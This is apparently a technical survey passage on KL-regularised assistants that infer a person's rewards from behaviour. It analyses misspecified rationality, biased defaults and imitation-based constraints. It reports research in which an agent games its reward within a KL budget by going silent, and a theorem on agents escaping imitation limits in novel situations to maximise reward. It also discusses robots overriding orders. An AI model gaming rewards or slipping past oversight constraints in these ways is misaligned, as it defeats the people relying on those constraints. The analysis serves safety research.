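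The last result is an upper bound, and the probability need not fall steadily towards it. The commuter takes B, their second-best route, 15 per cent of the time from habit alone. Given the true rewards, an assistant predicts B on 18 per cent of mornings if it assumes λ = 4, 26 per cent if it assumes λ = 1, and 5 per cent if it assumes λ = 0.25. A small overestimate of rationality may therefore do no damage, but a large one can do severe damage. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring towards a low β, which means a high λ̂, when a good estimate isn't available. This is sound advice for inferring a reward, but an assistant that also uses the inflated coefficient to choose its actions will lose some of the benefit.

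The effect of a wrong coefficient also depends on how the assistant estimates the reward. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then does what it thinks best. A wrong rationality level didn't change the robot's actions when it used maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the reward that makes the orders most probable, but did when it used the posterior mean. This fits the scale argument, since maximum likelihood lets the reward grow or shrink to absorb the error and a prior resists this. A developer who adds a prior to cope with scarce data therefore gives up some protection against a wrong coefficient. The confidence rule has the same weakness if it relies on a posterior, because a posterior needs a prior.

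### A coefficient that varies between situations

People take more care over some decisions than others. In Jacob and colleagues' chess experiments, search improved predictions of human moves more in slow games than in fast ones. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar difference among seven people, who compared paths almost perfectly but struggled to demonstrate them with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β separately for each kind of feedback improved what the program learned from demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons.

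Suppose the commuter books seats calmly the night before, with a coefficient of 0.5, and changes plans in a hurry at the station, with a coefficient of 2. The assistant uses a single coefficient, λ̂ = 1, for both. The better seat is worth 1 unit of reward more to the commuter than the alternative, and the better connection is worth 3 more. The gaps in log ratio are 1/0.5 = 2 for the seat and 3/2 = 1.5 for the connection, so the assistant infers reward differences of 2 and 1.5 and concludes that the seat matters more. If it can secure only one, it will choose the seat, which leaves the commuter 2 units of reward worse off than the connection would have.

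In general, if d₁ and d₂ are the true differences in reward and λ₁ and λ₂ the coefficients in the two situations, the assistant infers a ratio of

(d₁/d₂) · (λ₂/λ₁)

The order reverses when the situation with the larger difference in reward also has the larger coefficient, and the coefficients differ by a larger factor than the differences in reward do. Here, the coefficient is four times as large at the station, and the difference in reward is three times as large.

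Within each situation, the assistant still behaves sensibly. Its effective coefficient is 0.5/k at home and 2/k at the station, so matching reproduces the person's behaviour in both places, and weakening moves the person away from habit in the same proportion in both. The assistant goes wrong only when it trades one situation off against the other. Changing λ_A doesn't help, because that divides both inferred rewards by the same number. The confidence rule doesn't help either, because plenty of data from both situations will make both estimates precise.

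A different problem arises if the assistant assumes the same reward applies in both places. Suppose saving ten minutes is worth 1 everywhere, and the commuter's habits favour neither of two options. They choose the faster one 88 per cent of the time at home and 62 per cent at the station. An assistant that fits one reward to equal amounts of data from each place, with λ̂ = 1, infers a value of 1.11, which is close to the true value. But a matching assistant then picks the faster option 75 per cent of the time in both places, so it no longer copies the commuter in either. If it had observed the commuter mostly at the station, it would have inferred a lower value.

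Inferring a separate coefficient for each situation could fix this, but each one needs its own source of scale, such as a task with a known reward, and may not carry over even to other tasks of the same kind. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting β varied considerably between reward functions for simulated people who were too optimistic about their chances, but stayed nearly constant for simulated people who were short-sighted.

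The coefficient also affects which questions the assistant should ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback from careful people, while comparisons were more informative from noisy ones. A noisy person can give an uninformative demonstration in many ways, but a comparison has only two options. In a test where people were much better at comparisons than at demonstrations, a program that assumed the same β for both learned less because it chose its questions badly.

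### A person with a consistent bias

Noise averages out over many observations, but a bias in one direction does not. Suppose delays give route C a true reward of −1, and the commuter underestimates them so badly that they act as if C were worth 2. The assistant infers 0, 1 and 2, as before, and the true average rewards are:

| k | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 (habit) | 0.10 |
| 1 (matching) | 0.02 |
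| 2 | −0.35 |
| 4 | −0.89 |

Matching the KL coefficient inferred for the commuter repeats their mistake, and using a lower one makes it worse. The opposite bias, where the commuter undervalues C, does less damage. If C is worth 2 only because of a guaranteed seat on the way home, and the commuter never thinks that far ahead, they act as if C were worth nothing. A lower coefficient then moves them towards B and raises their average from 0.40 to as much as 1, but the assistant never discovers that C is better.

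Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events, and inferred each person's reward by exact Bayesian updating. When the inference wrongly assumed a noisy-rational person, the result could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because they don't notice a larger one further off. If they are assumed to have seen both, their choice implies that the distant reward can't be much better.

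Chan and colleagues measured success by the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the true reward, so confident errors scored very badly. They also fixed β at 10 for the wrong model, and Ghosal and colleagues' proofs suggest that a high β makes such errors worse. When Ghosal and colleagues instead fitted β to biased people, the results improved for people who were short-sighted or who judged an experience by its most intense moment. For simulated people with both biases, fitting β reduced the loss from 0.37 (with β = 1) to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random. A program with a perfect model of the biases had a loss of 0.05. Fitting β did not help with optimism, so it can partly correct for some biases but can't replace a model of them.

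A rough model of the bias may be enough. Chan and colleagues found that a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that used the noisy-rational model. A program that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better. Biased behaviour can also reveal preferences that more rational behaviour would not. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so the program learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them removed about half the program's uncertainty.

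#### How large an error can a slightly wrong model cause?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a discouraging answer and a more hopeful one. The discouraging one is a theorem about continuous actions, such as the exact time someone leaves home. For any recorded behaviour and any assumed model, they construct a person for whom the KL divergence between person and model is arbitrarily small in every situation, but the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. This person has a narrow spike of probability at each recorded action. A sufficiently narrow spike hardly affects the KL divergence, but it makes the recorded actions the most likely ones under a very different reward.

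Real people are unlikely to have spikes at exactly the moments an assistant happens to record. The more hopeful theorem rules them out by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch. Hong and colleagues then prove that

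average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between person and model

where c measures how sharply the probabilities curve as the reward changes. The KL divergence now counts only the situations the person actually visits. For a single noisy-rational decision in which the reward is an unknown weight times a known quantity, such as time saved, c is the smallest variance of that quantity under the policies considered, divided by λ_H². With the same variance, doubling the person's coefficient makes the bound four times as large. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who stay closest to their habits.

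The bound can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the KL divergence that short-sightedness can cause. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, the limit is 900, which is too large to be useful. Their experiments are more reassuring. They recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model more like this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, so the test was much easier than inferring what someone wants from their whole routine.

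Hong and colleagues bound the error in the inferred reward but not the loss from acting on it, because a new environment can magnify even a small error. A small k partly limits this loss by keeping the assistant near the default, but an assistant that weakens the regularisation has no such limit.

#### Can behaviour reveal the bias?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why a person's bias and reward can't both be inferred from behaviour alone. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, since a planner can account for their behaviour there as well.

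Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can lead to an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for any explanation that fits, an about equally simple one fits too, in which the person wants the opposite and always plans badly. They conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with informal arguments about how intricate human biases are.

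The KL model also fits a commuter who tends to move away from what they want. Multiplying the rewards and the coefficient by the same factor leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, even if the factor is −1, so rewards of 0, −1 and −2 with a coefficient of −1 fit perfectly. An assistant that acted on these rewards with an ordinary coefficient of 1 would take A on 93 per cent of mornings. Nobody would build such an assistant, but only because everyone assumes that people tend to move towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it can't come from observation. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so people must already share many such assumptions.

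This counts in favour of matching. At k = 1, the errors cancel in the familiar task, so the assistant doesn't need to separate what the person wants from how they go wrong. At any other value, it relies on having separated them correctly. But matching never corrects a bias, even one the commuter would be glad to lose.

### A person who is still learning

Suppose the commuter has just moved to the city. For the first fifty mornings, they think C is worth 0, and then they discover that it is worth 2. An assistant that pools the first hundred mornings infers a value of about 1.34 for C, with a standard error of about 0.3. If it matched the pooled behaviour, it would take C on 14 per cent of mornings, but the commuter now takes it on 23 per cent. After two hundred mornings, the inferred value is only 1.71. Using just the second fifty mornings would give the right value on average, with a slightly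 larger standard error of 0.35, but the assistant would have to know when the commuter's beliefs changed.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer in such cases. They first consider a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero over time. By assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one, the observer can predict the best action almost as well as the learner finds it. But the observer can't recover the rest of the reward function, because a learner who settles on one action reveals almost nothing about the others.

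For an assistant, weakening can therefore work well while the options stay the same, because it leads towards the action the person settles on. If that action becomes unavailable, the assistant may have no information about the person's second choice.

The other kind of learner follows the noisy-rational model but starts with wrong estimates of the rewards, which gradually converge to the true ones. This person keeps taking inferior actions with some probability, so an observer can learn more from their behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse an observer that counts how often the person has taken each action and applies the usual logarithmic formula to those frequencies. If the total error in the person's own estimates grows no faster than √T over T steps, the observer's total error grows as about √(T·log T), so its average error per step shrinks to zero.

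The guarantee applies only once the person has tried every action, and it weakens in proportion to how rare the rarest action is. It also assumes that the observer knows β. Real habits make some actions very rare, so convergence could be slow for the actions that an assistant with weaker regularisation would favour. The theory also covers only an observer who watches, whereas an assistant that chooses the route may stop the commuter from learning more about the alternatives.

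### Why a confident assistant can be wrong

The confidence rule relies on the posterior being wide when the inferred reward is wrong. But when the model of the person is misspecified, the posterior typically becomes narrow anyway. It concentrates on the reward that best predicts the person's behaviour, which may not be what the person wants.

After ten mornings with the commuter who is too optimistic about C, the assistant estimates that C is worth 2 more than A, with an error variance of about 0.62. In fact, C is worth 1 less than A. If the prior variance is 1, the rule from the previous section multiplies λ_A by 1.62. After four hundred mornings, the estimate is still 2 but the error variance is 0.016, so the rule increases λ_A by less than 2 per cent. The rule protects the commuter most in the first fortnight and steadily less after that, although the estimate stays wrong by 3.

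The worst-case reasoning described earlier fails for the same reason if it uses this posterior. With b = 1, the penalty for uncertainty, σ²/(2b), is only 0.008. An ensemble does no better if every member assumes that the commuter judges delays correctly. To be cautious here, the assistant needs either a set of models that includes the bias or a way to detect that its model fits badly.

### Treating a high fitted coefficient as a warning

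The coefficient itself may provide that second kind of evidence. If the assistant holds its reward estimate fixed and the person keeps doing things it didn't predict, the best-fitting λ rises. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) applies this idea to robots that move around people. It treats β as the robot's confidence in its own predictions, and the robot continually infers β by comparing people's movements with those predictions. When people moved as the model predicted, inferring β worked about as well as keeping it fixed. When people had goals or avoided obstacles that the model left out, the robot's paths were safer and more efficient than with a fixed β.

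*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a similar method that updates the probability of each value of β with Bayes' rule after every observed action. To apply the same calculation to the commuter, suppose the assistant is confident that the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and thinks coefficients of 0.5 and 4 are equally likely. It expects the commuter to take A on 17 per cent of mornings if the coefficient is 0.5, and on 74 per cent if it is 4. After the commuter takes A one morning, the probability that the coefficient is 0.5 falls from 50 to 19 per cent, and after a second morning on A it falls to 5 per cent. If the assistant raises λ_A in step with λ̂ and leaves the rewards alone, those two mornings are enough to move it most of the way back to the default. Low confidence moves predictions towards a uniform distribution in the robot papers, but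 towards habit in the KL model, and habit is usually a better guess about a person.

The warning works only if the assistant holds the reward fixed. If it refits the reward every time, smaller inferred rewards can account for the surprises, and λ̂ may not rise. A good fit also doesn't prove that the model is right. The optimistic commuter, for example, fits the noisy-rational model exactly. Ghosal and colleagues also found cases of extreme short-sightedness in which the model fitted well and β was nearly the same for every reward, but the inferred reward was worse than one based on the correct model of the bias.

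The hardest problem is that λ̂ can also be high because thinking takes effort, in which case the assistant should regularise less rather than be more cautious. A jump in λ̂ when the person enters a new situation suggests a fault in the model, and continual updating can catch such a jump. If the assistant can't tell the cause, it does less harm by assuming that its model is wrong, at least until it can ask.

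### When to do as the person says

A person's orders provide another check on the assistant's model of them. In Milli and colleagues' setting, a person orders an action and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks the person would prefer. If its model is correct, a robot that acts on the posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. With a noisier person, the robot can eventually improve more on obedience, but it takes longer to learn enough to do so. This result supports weakening in its most extreme form, where the robot always takes the action it rates highest.

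The case depends on the robot's model including the kinds of thing the person cares about. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out a relevant feature disobeys more often than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more often than it should, but still does better than one that always obeys. They conclude that a developer who is unsure which features matter should include too many rather than too few.

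They also found a way to detect a missing feature. A robot that uses maximum likelihood should nearly always follow a person's first order, because some set of preferences can usually explain a single order. If the robot would disobey that order, probably no preferences within its model could make the order the best choice. The same would happen with an assistant whose model of the commuter includes only time and money. If the commuter asks for a route that is both slower and more expensive than another, no weighting of time against money can explain the request. The commuter may have made a mistake, but if they ask again the next day, the assistant should book the route and find out what its model is missing. The commuter might simply like that the route includes a walk through the park.

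## What happens when the estimate of the default policy is wrong?

The previous section assumed that the assistant knew the commuter's true default policy. In practice it has to estimate the default, which is harder than estimating behaviour because the commuter rarely acts purely from habit. An error in the estimate doesn't affect a matching assistant in a familiar task, but part of the error remains at other ratios.

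### How the error enters the policy

Let e(a) be the error in the estimated default, on a logarithmic scale:

e(a) = log π̂0(a) − log π0(a)

It is positive for an action that the assistant thinks is more habitual than it really is, and negative for one it thinks is less habitual. The formula in k makes the assistant's policy proportional to π_H(a)^k · π̂0(a)^(1−k). Writing both policies in terms of the true default, and collecting the powers of π0, gives

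π_A(a) proportional to π0(a) · exp( k·r(a)/λ_H + (1 − k)·e(a) )

If the estimated default were correct, the exponent would contain only the first term. The second term is the remaining error, which is zero at k = 1 and grows as k moves away from 1 in either direction. When k is below 1, the assistant overuses actions that it wrongly believes to be habitual. When k is above 1, the error has the opposite sign, so if the assistant underestimates how often the commuter takes a route from habit, it mistakes the habit for a preference and steers them towards that route.

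If the estimated frequency of an action is too low by a factor of f, the assistant gives that action f^(k−1) times the weight it should have. For example, an estimate of half the true frequency doubles the weight at k = 2 and multiplies it by eight at k = 4.

### Assuming a uniform default

As in the earlier example, an assistant that assumes a uniform default infers the rewards in reverse order. The commuter's average reward is then:

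| k | Correct default | Uniform default assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.866 |
| 1 (matching) | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| 2 | 1.416 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 0.142 |
| No regularisation | 2.000 | 0 |

At k = 2 the assistant takes A on 68 per cent of mornings, and the commuter does worse than they would have alone. With no regularisation the assistant always takes A, which is worth nothing.

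At k = 0.5, the wrong default raises the average from 0.439 to 0.866, but only because the routes the commuter rarely takes happen to be the better ones. An assistant with a small k stays near its estimated default, here by using all three routes about equally. If the rewards of A, B and C were 2, 1 and 0, so that habit favoured the best route, the same assistant would earn 1.67 at k = 0.5, compared with 1.86 for one with the correct default and 1.92 for the commuter alone. With those rewards, assuming a uniform default would help slightly at k = 2, because mistaking a good habit for a preference does no harm.

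The slope formula from the discussion of weakening shows how much error the assistant can tolerate. The inferred reward is now proportional to r − λ_H·e, so starting from k = 1, a small increase in k helps only if

Var(r) > λ_H · Cov(r, e)

where both quantities are calculated under the commuter's own policy. For the original rewards and a uniform default, the left side is 0.67 and the right side is 0.94, so weakening hurts. If the assistant's estimate lay somewhere between the true default and a uniform one, weakening would begin to hurt once the estimated share of A fell below about 49 per cent, when the true share is 80. A moderate error in this direction reduces the benefit of weakening without reversing it.

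### Getting the default from records

An assistant with records of someone's behaviour can do better than a uniform guess. But the records usually include choices that the person thought about, so the estimate will often lie between the true default and π_H. Suppose it is proportional to π0·exp(s·r/λ_H), where s is 0 for pure habit and 1 for the person's actual behaviour. The assistant then acts as if it had the correct default and a ratio of

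1 + (1 − s)·(k − 1)

With s = 0.5, an intended ratio of 2 becomes 1.5, and the commuter gets 1.08 instead of 1.42. At s = 1, the assistant infers that every route is equally good and copies the commuter whatever k is. This error is fairly harmless, since it only brings the assistant closer to matching. The chess networks that Jacob and colleagues used as defaults probably had some of this error, because they learned from moves that players had thought about.

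Estimating a person's default from other people's behaviour is riskier. If most commuters in the city choose B out of habit, an assistant that uses their habits as the default will conclude that this commuter particularly likes A, when this commuter may just have a different habit.

Even with records of pure habit, the estimate of the default has sampling error. With fifty mornings of habit and fifty of ordinary behaviour, the standard error in the log frequency of C is about 0.62 for habit and 0.26 for behaviour, so most of the uncertainty about C's reward comes from the default. This will be common for the actions a person values most, because the person takes them more often than habit alone would dictate, and the habit records therefore contain fewer examples. There is also an 8 per cent chance that C never appears in the fifty mornings of habit, in which case the formula would give it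 an infinite reward.

### A new task

Now suppose the assistant carries the inferred reward over to a new task, where the true default is π0′ and the error in its estimate is e′. The inferred reward still contains the old error, so the policy becomes

π_A′(a) proportional to π0′(a) · exp( k·r(a)/λ_H + e′(a) − k·e(a) )

At k = 1 the error is e′ − e, so matching is safe only if the assistant misjudges the default in the same way in both tasks.

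It may fail to do so even when its assumptions haven't changed. Suppose the commuter moves to a new city that has the same three kinds of journey, but where they have no habits. They would take the best journey on 67 per cent of mornings and earn an average reward of 1.58. The assistant still assumes a uniform default, which is correct in the new city. But it also still uses the backward rewards it inferred in the old city, so at k = 1 it takes the worst journey on 51 per cent of mornings and earns an average of 0.73. Weakening the KL penalty to k = 2 lowers that average to 0.47. A better estimate of the new default can't fix the problem unless the assistant also goes back and infers the reward again.

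If e and e′ are equally large and have a correlation of ρ across actions, the variance of the combined error is proportional to 1 + k² − 2ρk, which is smallest at k = ρ. In a familiar task the errors are identical, so ρ is 1 and matching removes them. If the errors are unrelated, the variance is smallest at k = 0, where the assistant ignores the inferred reward. Matching therefore offers no special protection in an unfamiliar task. The best choice of k isn't necessarily ρ, though, because the influence of the true reward also grows with k.

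The effect of a wrong default also depends on where the reward came from. If the commuter tells the assistant what each route is worth, the default doesn't affect the inference, and the error in the policy is e′ whatever λ_A is. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines this situation in language-model training, where the reward comes from people's comparisons. If the reference model favours the worse of two responses strongly enough, a model trained with a KL penalty will favour it too, even with a correct reward, though a smaller coefficient can reverse this.

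Suppose the commuter says that B is worth 1 more than A, but the assistant thinks they take A from habit 20 times as often as B. The assistant will favour B only if λ_A is below 0.33. With the correct ratio of 5.3, it would favour B at any λ_A below 0.60. Lowering λ_A therefore reduces the effect of a wrong default when the reward has an independent source, but can increase it when the reward is inferred from behaviour.

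### Doubting the reward but not the default

When the evidence for the reward is weak, the confidence rule moves the assistant towards its estimated default. If that estimate is wrong, the assistant makes its largest errors when the rule is meant to make it most cautious. In the earlier averaging example, one month of observation multiplied the coefficient by 5, so a matching assistant would act as if k were 0.2. With a uniform default, it would take C on 31 per cent of mornings. The commuter takes C on 23 per cent, and would take it on only 5 per cent from habit, so if C were an expensive or unsafe route, the assistant would be less cautious than the commuter.

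The reward-uncertainty methods for language models also treat the default as known. In *POETS*, the ensemble members have different implied rewards but share one reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of several reward estimates, each based on log ratios to a single reference. Disagreement between the reward estimates therefore doesn't reflect errors in the reference. This is reasonable for a language model, because the developer has the reference model and can calculate its probabilities exactly, but the commuter's habits have to be estimated.

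An assistant could keep several possible defaults and infer a separate reward from each. In a familiar task, the resulting policies would all agree at k = 1 and differ more as k moved away from 1. So doubt about the default is a reason to move k towards 1, while doubt about the reward can be a reason to move it towards 0. The assistant therefore needs to know which of the two it is unsure about to tell which way to move k.

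### Defaults that are too certain

When an assistant has only a few examples of someone's habits, its estimate of their default behaviour may be overconfident in situations the examples don't cover. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this problem in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. They fitted a default policy to expert demonstrations, using a neural network that gave a mean and a variance for each movement, then trained a robot with a KL penalty for departing from that default. The variance, which represents the policy's uncertainty, was reasonable near the demonstrations but fell almost to zero elsewhere, where there was no data.

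If the robot's policy and the default have the same variance σ0², moving the average action by δ costs

λ_A · δ² / (2σ0²)

Understating the standard deviation by a factor of 10 therefore has the same effect as multiplying the coefficient by 100. Because this happens only in unfamiliar situations, a developer can't correct it by lowering λ_A everywhere. Rudner and colleagues confirmed the effect by changing only the default's variance, with its mean fixed at a level that achieved 60 per cent of the best performance. As the variance shrank, the penalty grew sharply and training became unstable or reached lower rewards.

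Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. Given 25 demonstrations, a simulated robot hand opened a door 90 per cent of the time after 100,000 steps of practice. The leading earlier method needed four times as many steps. To check that the variance was responsible, they compared defaults with the same mean but different estimates of variance. The robot succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process, but at most 20 per cent of the time with ensembles and other common neural-network methods. Setting a minimum variance wasn't enough. In a running task, one demonstration worked as well as fifteen, but using all 15,000 data points lengthened each round of training from 12 seconds to 47.

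These robots had a known reward, but an overconfident default can do more damage when the assistant also uses it to infer the reward. Suppose a commuter's departure time varies around 8:00 with a standard deviation of ten minutes, entirely from habit, and they don't care when they leave. An assistant with few records estimates the standard deviation at one minute. It can then explain the real variation only by inferring that the commuter likes to leave at unusual times, so it assigns a reward 49.5·λ̂ higher to leaving ten minutes early or late than to leaving at 8:00. A matching assistant still copies the commuter, but once k exceeds about 1.01, the assistant prefers increasingly extreme times and will choose the earliest or latest departure available.

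### Staying close to an imitation of a person

The estimated default can also give too much probability to actions the person would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent with an imperfect reward and a limit on its KL divergence from an imitation of people its designers trust. The designers hope this will stop the agent from doing things those people would never do, but the paper shows that the agent can stay within the limit and still behave unlike those people.

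Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence of the person from the imitation is only 0.001, so the imitation looks very accurate. An agent that copies it exactly has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the person, because divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Training penalises an imitator mainly for missing things the person does, while the agent's penalty allows any action to which the imitator gives enough probability, even if it does so by mistake.

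In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) work out what a learner needs to guarantee a small divergence from its teacher in the direction that the agent's penalty measures. In their setting, the teacher reports the probabilities of its actions, and no policy the learner considers may have an infinite divergence from the teacher. A person can't report such probabilities, and the second condition rules out the case of an action they would never take. Liu, Wei and Zimmert also find that if the teacher reveals only the probability of each action taken, the learner may need much more data from its own attempts than from watching the teacher, because its own attempts may not include the actions the teacher prefers. This suggests that an assistant should watch the commuter's choices and not rely only on their ratings of its suggestions.

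#### What happens in new situations

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the person, gives more weight to models with shorter programs, and updates those weights on everything it observes. For any such model, another makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and from then on predicts actions that pursue the agent's reward. Behaviour observed before the event can't distinguish the two. The second model gets less weight because its program is longer, but the difference isn't very large if the event and the reward are simple to describe.

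When the event occurs, an agent can follow the second model and get close to the highest possible reward. The agent's total divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is at most roughly the extra length of that model's program. If the second model had a millionth of the weight, the total would be at most log 1,000,000, or about 13.8.

This matters for the choice of coefficient because the agent incurs most of the penalty only once. With a fixed default, an assistant that always took C would incur a penalty of 3.0 every morning. The ideal imitator, however, treats the agent's first unusual actions as evidence about what the person does and then predicts more of them, so the penalty shrinks. If the change of behaviour gained 0.1 units of reward a day and λ_A were 1, the accumulated reward would offset the total penalty after 138 days. A larger coefficient would delay that point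 but not prevent it.

More training data hardly helps, because the limit on the divergence depends on the data only through the complexity of the new event, and events simple enough to describe keep occurring for the first time. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and a real agent may not be able to find the high-reward policy. The result is also worrying only if the reward is wrong enough that near-maximal reward would be bad for people. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation distance, another common measure of difference between policies, would raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even with a perfect imitation. They don't conclude that developers should abandon the KL divergence.

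#### An experiment with a language model

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the agent's default policy. The agent earned more reward when a second program rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers first tried a constant KL penalty, as most developers do, but couldn't find a good coefficient because the agent either learned almost nothing or found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty. They instead gave the agent a fixed KL divergence budget of 10 or 20 per 256-token conversation.

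With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came when the agent first went silent, and staying silent added little. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same less consistently. When conversations were longer but the budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 and more frequent at 20, so a low average divergence per token did not mean that the agent was behaving normally.

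A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour that the default would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers stay silent even that often, so the agent probably diverged more from real teachers than from the imitation of them. Another language model chose the untrained default's conversations over the agent's in 84.7 per cent of comparisons at a divergence budget of 10 and 88.7 per cent at a budget of 20.

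This is limited evidence for the theorem. The experiment had one task and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent earned too little reward. Nobody measured how often human teachers stay silent. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence was a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the link between reward and simplicity in their argument. The experiment does show an agent using a modest KL budget to move a real imitator into a pattern that people would find odd.

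### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose setting the default's probabilities deliberately too low, based on an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps every model of the person that remains plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the person with the remaining probability.

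Suppose two models of the commuter's habits remain plausible. One gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the other gives them 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. The imitator takes A with probability 0.60, B with 0.15 and C with 0.05, and asks the commuter on the remaining 20 per cent of mornings. If any plausible model gave C a probability of zero, the imitator would never take C without asking.

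As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates the probability of any action. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The designer sets a threshold that determines how many models count as plausible. To be confident of including the true model, they have to set the threshold well below that model's prior weight, which they can only guess. A lower threshold is safer but leads to more questions.

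If we cube the imitator's probability of asking at each decision and add up the results over unlimited time, the sum is finite. The imitator must therefore ask less and less often, but the decline may be slow. A probability of 1/t^0.35 at decision t would keep this sum finite and still mean about 140 questions in the first thousand decisions. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic system. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic, because its members might all leave out the same possibility.

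Their agent receives its reward from outside, but an assistant that infers the reward needs an extra precaution. If it also uses the low estimate for inference, e is zero or negative for every action, and above k = 1 the assistant favours the actions whose habitual frequency it has underestimated most. It could instead use the highest plausible frequency for each action when inferring the reward, and the lowest when acting. In the formula for a new task, e is then never negative and e′ never positive, so the error can only lower an action's weight. But the assistant would lose the cancellation at k = 1 and no longer copy the commuter in familiar situations.

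*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a similar rule that a computer can run. The rule draws a candidate from one of several models at random, and accepts it with a probability that is low when some models assign the candidate a much lower probability than the others do. If it accepts nothing after a set number of rounds, it gives no answer. With the two models of the commuter and the strictest setting, one round gives the same probabilities as the pessimistic imitator. Allowing a second round cuts the share of mornings without an answer from 20 to 4 per cent.

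The designer chooses a number, s, of models to rely on, without having to know which ones are safe. The risk of a harmful output is then at most the number of rounds times the average risk of the s safest models. The rule works poorly when the models rarely agree, and Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even harmless language models had little overlap. It also doesn't protect against a mistake that all the models share.

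#### Is it too cautious?

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the imitation with a human or other trusted mentor who acts in person, so the agent doesn't need to estimate what the mentor would do. The agent pursues reward but allows for a very large loss that it has never experienced. After a long run of good results, it expects familiar behaviour to be safe but can't rule out that something new will cause the loss. The mentor takes over when the agent's expected reward falls below a threshold. The agent also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn from the mentor.

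They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor or better, almost all of the time. If L is large enough, it also never causes a simply described event before a mentor has done so. The expected number of safety handovers is at most

L/(1 − γ) · log(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 100, γ = 0.99 and w equal to one in a million, this allows about 138,000 handovers. The total is finite, but it could be far more than one person would tolerate, and each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the L required. This agent isn't computable either. Ebtekar and Cohen also accept that it can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so some harmless actions remain unavailable to it.

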